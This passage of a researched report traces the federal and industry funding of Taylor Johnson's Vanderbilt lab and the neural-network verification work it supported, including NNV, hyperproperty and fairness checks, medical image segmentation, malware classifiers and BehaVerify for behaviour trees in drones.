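The tools page also lists a 2019 paper on verifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as one for emergency braking. Johnson's students wrote it with Johnson and Koutsoukos, both co-PIs on the DARPA contract, so the contract probably paid for some of the work. The listing doesn't prove this, because the page also includes the lab's first neural network paper, which the lab finished months before the contract began.

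Earlier Air Force support also contributed a good deal to NNV. It uses HyST to read models of physical machines, and AFOSR's second Young Investigator grant was running while the lab built the tool. DARPA most clearly influenced what the lab applied its methods to, above all the undersea vehicle. The mathematics continued research the lab had already begun, and NNV still used star sets in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

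### Sandeep Neema's posts at DARPA and Vanderbilt

Neema was a program manager at DARPA from July 2016 to September 2022 and became a professor of computer science at Vanderbilt in August 2020, about two years before leaving DARPA, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. Neema, who also holds a doctorate from Vanderbilt, conceived and managed Assured Autonomy and the neurosymbolic program that later funded the lab.

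Vanderbilt won its contract in an open competition more than two years before the professorship began. The overlap matters more for later decisions, because the contract was still running in August 2020 and the government extended it at some point. HigherGov's summary does not say when the extension was made or who approved it. DARPA's profile does not describe Neema's part in choosing the winning bids or in decisions about Vanderbilt after August 2020. By 9 May 2022 William Martin was leading the program, according to an official notice that lists DARPA as the sponsor. These dates show a close professional connection between the program's manager and one of its contractors, but they are not evidence of improper influence.

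### Other awards from 2018 to 2020

The National Security Agency funded the $14.75 million Science of Security Lablet from 2018 to 2023. Koutsoukos led it, with researchers at Vanderbilt, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas. An even split among the seventeen people Johnson names would give each less than $900,000, so the lab may have received less from the Lablet than from the smaller DARPA contract.

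From 2018 to 2021, the Office of Naval Research provided $640,000 for verifying ship power networks. Ali Davoudi led the grant, as he had the earlier microgrid projects with Johnson. The work covered direct-current networks that rely on many electronic power converters, devices Johnson had already studied as a doctoral student.

Three NSF grants also supported subjects that the lab already knew well:

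- **Testing design tools (2019–2022).** Johnson and Christoph Csallner continued their search for bugs in programs such as Simulink, now using deep learning to generate test models.
- **Hosting verification tools online (2019–2021).** This grant supported tools on CPS-VO, the research hub that already had a page for HyST.
- **Operator theory (2020–2023).** Johnson worked with Joel Rosenfeld, a former postdoctoral researcher in the lab, and Rushikesh Kamalapurkar on ways to work out a system's equations from records of its behaviour.

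The totals in Johnson's CV leave at most about $727,000 for these three grants together. Results again came before the third grant, which began in 2020, a year after Rosenfeld, Kamalapurkar, Johnson and a colleague released a paper on its subject. Vanderbilt University lists that paper among the DARPA project's verification publications, so an outsider could easily credit the research to either sponsor.

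MathWorks gave $32,000, less than half of one percent of the DARPA contract. The company has a direct commercial interest in the lab's tools because it makes Simulink, which the lab searches for bugs, and MATLAB, the programming environment in which NNV runs.

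## Awards since 2021: neurosymbolic systems, malware and medical imaging

The awards that began after 2020 paid the lab to check new kinds of requirements and to apply its methods to medical scans, malware detectors and surveillance drones. The listed amounts total $7.5 million, three quarters of which is for one DARPA team project.

| Sponsor | Headline amount | Dates | Subject | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
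| AFOSR | $200,000 | Dec 2021–Dec 2023 | Hyperproperties | Johnson |
| NSF | $50,000 | Aug 2022–Jan 2023 | Workshop on AI safety and trust | Johnson |
| NSF | $750,000 | Oct 2022–Sep 2025 | Medical imaging | Johnson |
| NSF | $100,000 | Oct 2022–Mar 2025 | NNV for industry | Johnson |
| AFOSR | Not listed | 2023–2024 | Hyperproperties | Not listed |
| DARPA | $5,673,000 | Mar 2023–Feb 2027 | Neurosymbolic systems | Gabor Karsai |
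| National Security Agency (NSA) | $25,000 | Sep 2023–Aug 2024 | Computing for verification | Johnson |
| NSA | $750,000 | Oct 2023–Sep 2026 | Malware classifiers | Kevin Leach |

### Hyperproperties

An ordinary safety requirement concerns one run of a system at a time, while a hyperproperty compares several runs. For example, the motor controller from the earlier sections takes a sensor reading x between 0 and 2 and sets a speed of max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x). "The speed never exceeds 2.5" is an ordinary requirement because a single reading could violate it. It takes two readings to violate "Readings within 0.1 of each other give speeds within 0.1 of each other", so that requirement is a hyperproperty.

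The controller satisfies this hyperproperty. For readings between 0 and 1, the speed is 2 − x, which falls exactly as fast as the reading rises, and for readings between 1 and 2 it stays at 1. The controller would fail if the speeds had to be within 0.05 of each other, because readings of 0.2 and 0.3 give speeds of 1.8 and 1.7, which are both safe but differ by 0.1.

A verifier can turn the hyperproperty into an ordinary requirement by analyzing two copies of the network together and allowing only pairs of inputs that differ by at most 0.1. This makes the problem much larger, because two copies of a network with n neurons have up to 2²ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ.

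AFOSR's $200,000 came through a "Trusted AI" challenge that involved AFRL and the non-profit Griffiss Institute. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a research consortium of technology companies, recommended a $240,000 award on the same subject, for hyperproperties of generative AI models, to start in January 2021. Vanderbilt declined it because of concerns about the contract's intellectual property terms, according to Johnson, who does not specify them. The award would have been more than six times the $36,000 in company money itemised in the CV.

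Checking fairness is a practical use of hyperproperties. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the lab's verification tool and its tests on two small networks that classify people from census records. One test changes only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, and requires the classification to stay the same. NNV proved this for 89 percent of cases on one network and 87 percent on the other. A harder test also lets the person's other attributes vary slightly. As the permitted variation rose from 0.01 to 0.10, the proven share fell from 87 to 22 percent on the first network and from 86 to 27 percent on the second. The paper does not credit AFOSR, so the Air Force may not have paid for this work.

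### NSF: medical scans and industrial users

The $750,000 imaging award came from NSF's Formal Methods in the Field program. Johnson leads the project with Vanderbilt colleagues Ipek Oguz and Meiyi Ma. Much of the work is on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, for example as lung or background. A verifier therefore has to check thousands of labels per image, rather than the single label an ordinary classifier gives.

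In a one-page project summary, *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) call their work the first formal verification of medical image segmentation. They also describe extending it to three-dimensional MRI scans, in which the networks are used to find multiple sclerosis lesions. The summary gives no success rates or scan counts.

Exact analysis cannot cope with large segmentation networks, so the lab also uses a statistical method:

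1. Train a simpler model to imitate the network.
2. Run both on randomly chosen inputs and record how far apart their outputs are.
3. Choose a margin that covers nearly all of these gaps.
4. Compute the simpler model's reachable set, widen it by the margin and compare it with the safety requirement.

Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They used 9,230 random inputs for each of three requirements, and NNV confirmed each requirement in about two minutes. The result guarantees, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, that a new random input has at least a 99.9 percent chance of giving an output inside the widened set. The sample has to be this large because inputs that give outputs outside the set may be rare. If they made up one in 1,000 inputs, a sample of 9,230 would contain at least two of them more than 99.9 percent of the time.

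This guarantee is weaker than formal verification. An attacker does not choose inputs at random and may look for the one in 1,000 that fails. Random scanner noise is closer to what the method assumes, but only if the researchers' samples resemble it. The lab's *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to segmentation networks. Tumlin and colleagues say they have also used it on lung X-rays but give no figures.

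To handle video and three-dimensional scans, the lab extended its ImageStars to "VolumeStars", whose centre and directions are stacks of images. In a test on four-frame videos of handwritten digits, NNV proved in seven of ten cases that small changes could not alter the label, but it could not decide the other three. Medical scans are much larger, and Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that memory and running time grow with the size and number of frames.

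NSF's $100,000 award funded work to make NNV more useful to industry. Johnson shared the project with Hoang-Dung Tran, a former doctoral student who had helped build NNV and was by then at the University of Nebraska. NNV 2.0, released in 2023, can read ONNX, a file format that many developers use to exchange neural networks. This feature fits the award's aim, although other grants may have contributed to it.

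NNV still requires MATLAB, a commercial product, so the lab has rewritten it in Python as n2v, which needs no paid licence. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, NNV came fifth and n2v eighth out of 13 tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Stanley Bak, Johnson's former collaborator at AFRL, took second place with Doug Wehbe. They had built their tool in two months with the AI coding program Claude Code, and it finished ahead of NNV despite NNV's years of funded development.

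MathWorks, the lab's former sponsor, now sells a verification library. Tumlin and colleagues compared it with the lab's tool, NNV, on 20 cases from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. NNV proved 10 and the MathWorks library proved none. On a network that reads handwritten digits, both proved all 25 cases at every setting. NNV was faster when the permitted image changes were small but slower when they were large.

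NSF's remaining $50,000 paid for the 2022 workshop on safety and trust in systems that use AI. Johnson lists Jerry Zhu, Kate Saenko and Pavithra Prabhakar as partners in that award.

### Malware classifiers

The $750,000 malware award is part of the NSA's Science of Security program. Leach, a Vanderbilt computer scientist, leads the project, with Johnson as co-PI. Its title, "Improving Malware Classifiers with Plausible Novel Samples", suggests the researchers create realistic new examples of malware to make detectors more reliable.

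A malware classifier is a neural network that labels programs as harmful or safe. An attacker can try to fool it without changing what the program does, for instance by adding harmless bytes to the end of the file. Verification means proving that no permitted combination of such changes makes the network label a harmful program as safe.

Johnson's CV lists two papers with Leach that fit the award's subject. In April 2024 they published a case study, with three of the lab's students, on verifying two kinds of detector, one that reads a list of a program's features and one that reads an image made from the program. The paper came out six months after the award began, so the group may have done much of the work before the award. The second paper, from February 2025, presents a way to remove a backdoor from a classifier after training. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may create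 such a backdoor by teaching the classifier to treat any file with a secret marker as safe.

Malware has also become a standard test for verification tools. VNN-COMP 2026 included 150 malware cases on three networks, the largest with about 1.5 million parameters. The cases were in the regular track, which is for problems that at least half of the participating teams voted to include.

The NSA's other award, $25,000 through the Georgia Tech Research Institute, was for high-performance computing. Exact analysis involves many sets, which NNV can process in parallel, so it can finish more cases with more processors.

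### DARPA's surveillance and reconnaissance project

DARPA's $5.67 million contract is part of its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program. Karsai leads the Vanderbilt project and Johnson is one of several co-PIs, the same roles they had in Assured Autonomy.

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or planning structures. In a drone, a network might recognise vehicles in camera images while written rules decide where to fly next. Supporters expect such systems to need less training and be easier to verify. Vanderbilt University's project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems*, acknowledges that nobody has yet substantiated these benefits in convincing, large-scale examples.

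The project's test case is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An autonomous system has to plan and carry out a mission and produce a "common operating picture", a shared account of what is where in the area. The team is developing components and methods for assuring them, including software that generates difficult training missions and software that reassesses risk during a mission.

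### Behaviour trees that contain neural networks

The lab's main work for ANSR is on behaviour trees, which robots use to choose actions. They first became popular in video games such as *Halo 2*, where they control computer-run characters. A signal called a tick starts the tree, which then works through its branches in order. In a simple example, a drone's tree first checks whether the drone has reached its target. If it has, the tree requests a new target; otherwise, it moves to a branch that picks the next direction.

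In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) let a neural network make that last choice. Their tool, BehaVerify, translates the tree and its surroundings into a form that an existing program, nuXmv, can check. The two main ways it can represent the network are to reproduce the network's arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, or to run the network once on every possible input and store the answers in a table. Their largest grid example had 6.25 million possible inputs, as many as there are pairs of drone and target positions on a 50-by-50 grid. They also modelled a simplified version of ACAS Xu with five networks.

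Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, give detailed results for a smaller grid of 10 by 10 squares with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks with 1,000 neurons each. One made no errors on its training data and the other was 99.95 percent accurate. There are 10,000 combinations of drone and target positions, so BehaVerify stored 10,000 answers for each network. The researchers then checked two requirements:

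- **The drone never enters an obstacle.** BehaVerify proved this for both networks in less than a second each.
- **The drone always reaches its target eventually, unless the target is inside an obstacle.** BehaVerify proved this only for the network without errors. The other network could keep choosing an action that made no progress, so the drone stopped short of its target forever.

Checking the network on its own would not easily reveal this failure, because staying still is harmless in any single step and becomes a failure only when the drone keeps doing it. The example is therefore a good argument for verifying the whole system, as DARPA wanted.

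BehaVerify can also check large trees. It combines a whole tick into one step, whereas a straightforward translation treats every visit to a node as a separate step. On a tree with 263 nodes, this cut the time for one check from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds. On a tree with 2,055 nodes, BehaVerify took 2.24 seconds, while the straightforward version exceeded its five-minute limit. The researchers also recreated another group's drone controller and found that an earlier low-battery event could prevent the drone from landing when the battery became critical.

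The results are exact for these networks, but the table method works only when there are few enough possible inputs to list, and a camera image has far too many. The lab has put verified trees on underwater vehicles and quadcopters, but its published proofs for trees with neural networks are still far from covering a surveillance drone that interprets live images.

Serbinowska and Johnson published their first BehaVerify paper in September 2022, about six months before the ANSR project began. The work on trees that contain neural networks came out two years into the project.

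### Several sponsors for one result

The lab's recent papers often acknowledge several awards together. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), which Johnson's lab wrote with other groups, is one example. The table shows which of this section's awards each publication acknowledges.

| Award | Serbinowska and colleagues (2026) | Tumlin and colleagues (2026) | VNN-COMP 2025 report |
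|---|---|---|---|
| AFOSR, hyperproperties (FA9550-22-1-0019) | No | No | Yes |
| NSF, medical imaging (2220401) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSF, NNV for industry (2220426) | No | No | Yes |
| DARPA, ANSR (FA8750-23-C-0518) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department (DE-SC0025528) | Yes | Yes | No |

An award's subject is therefore a poor guide to the work it helped to pay for. The medical imaging grant appears in the BehaVerify paper, which mentions medical uses of behaviour trees but verifies no medical system. Tumlin and colleagues describe a malware benchmark but do not credit the NSA. One reason may be that awards often pay for people, and one student or postdoctoral researcher may contribute to several projects.

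According to the 2025 competition report, MathWorks and CEA-List, an institute of France's atomic energy commission, paid for that year's computing. This helps to explain why Johnson's CV names CEA as a sponsor. Johnson co-founded the competition and helps to run it, so CEA's support may have gone to the event rather than the lab's research. CEA-List also competes, and its verifier PyRAT came third in 2026. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and publish the results, which makes favouritism towards a sponsor's or organiser's tool easier to detect.

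### Student fellowships

Three doctoral students brought in their own federal support. Nathaniel Hamilton won a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate fellowship in 2019 and Preston Robinette won one in 2021. Anne Tumlin, a lead author of *NNV3*, won the Department of Energy's Computational Science Graduate Fellowship in 2024. Johnson values Robinette's and Tumlin's fellowships at about $500,000 each, which together is nearly as much as the $1.13 million in listed awards that Johnson has led since 2021.

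The Energy Department award in the table is probably Tumlin's fellowship, since Tumlin is an author of both 2026 papers. Fellowships seem to let students change topics. Robinette won the defence fellowship with a proposal on reinforcement learning, but the CV lists Robinette's dissertation topic as verifying networks that hide information or watermarks in data.

### The position in December 2026

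Based on the dates in the October 2025 CV, the DARPA project is the only listed award still running, and it ends on 28 February 2027. The NSF imaging grant ended in September 2025 and the NSA malware grant in September 2026. None of the listed awards began after October 2023.

The lab may have more support than these dates suggest. Both 2026 papers credit the NSF imaging grant about a year after its listed end. NSF often extends grants and may have extended this one, or the papers may include work from before September 2025. Tumlin and colleagues also credit NSF award 2325416, which is in neither of Johnson's lists. The award could be new funding for the lab, but it could equally belong to a co-author, since two of them work at the University of Texas at Dallas.

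The CV doesn't list any federal grant as cancelled, but it is more than a year old, so it can't show whether the federal research cuts of 2025 and 2026 have affected the lab. The DARPA project's end date may not be final, because the government extended the lab's previous DARPA contract by more than two years.
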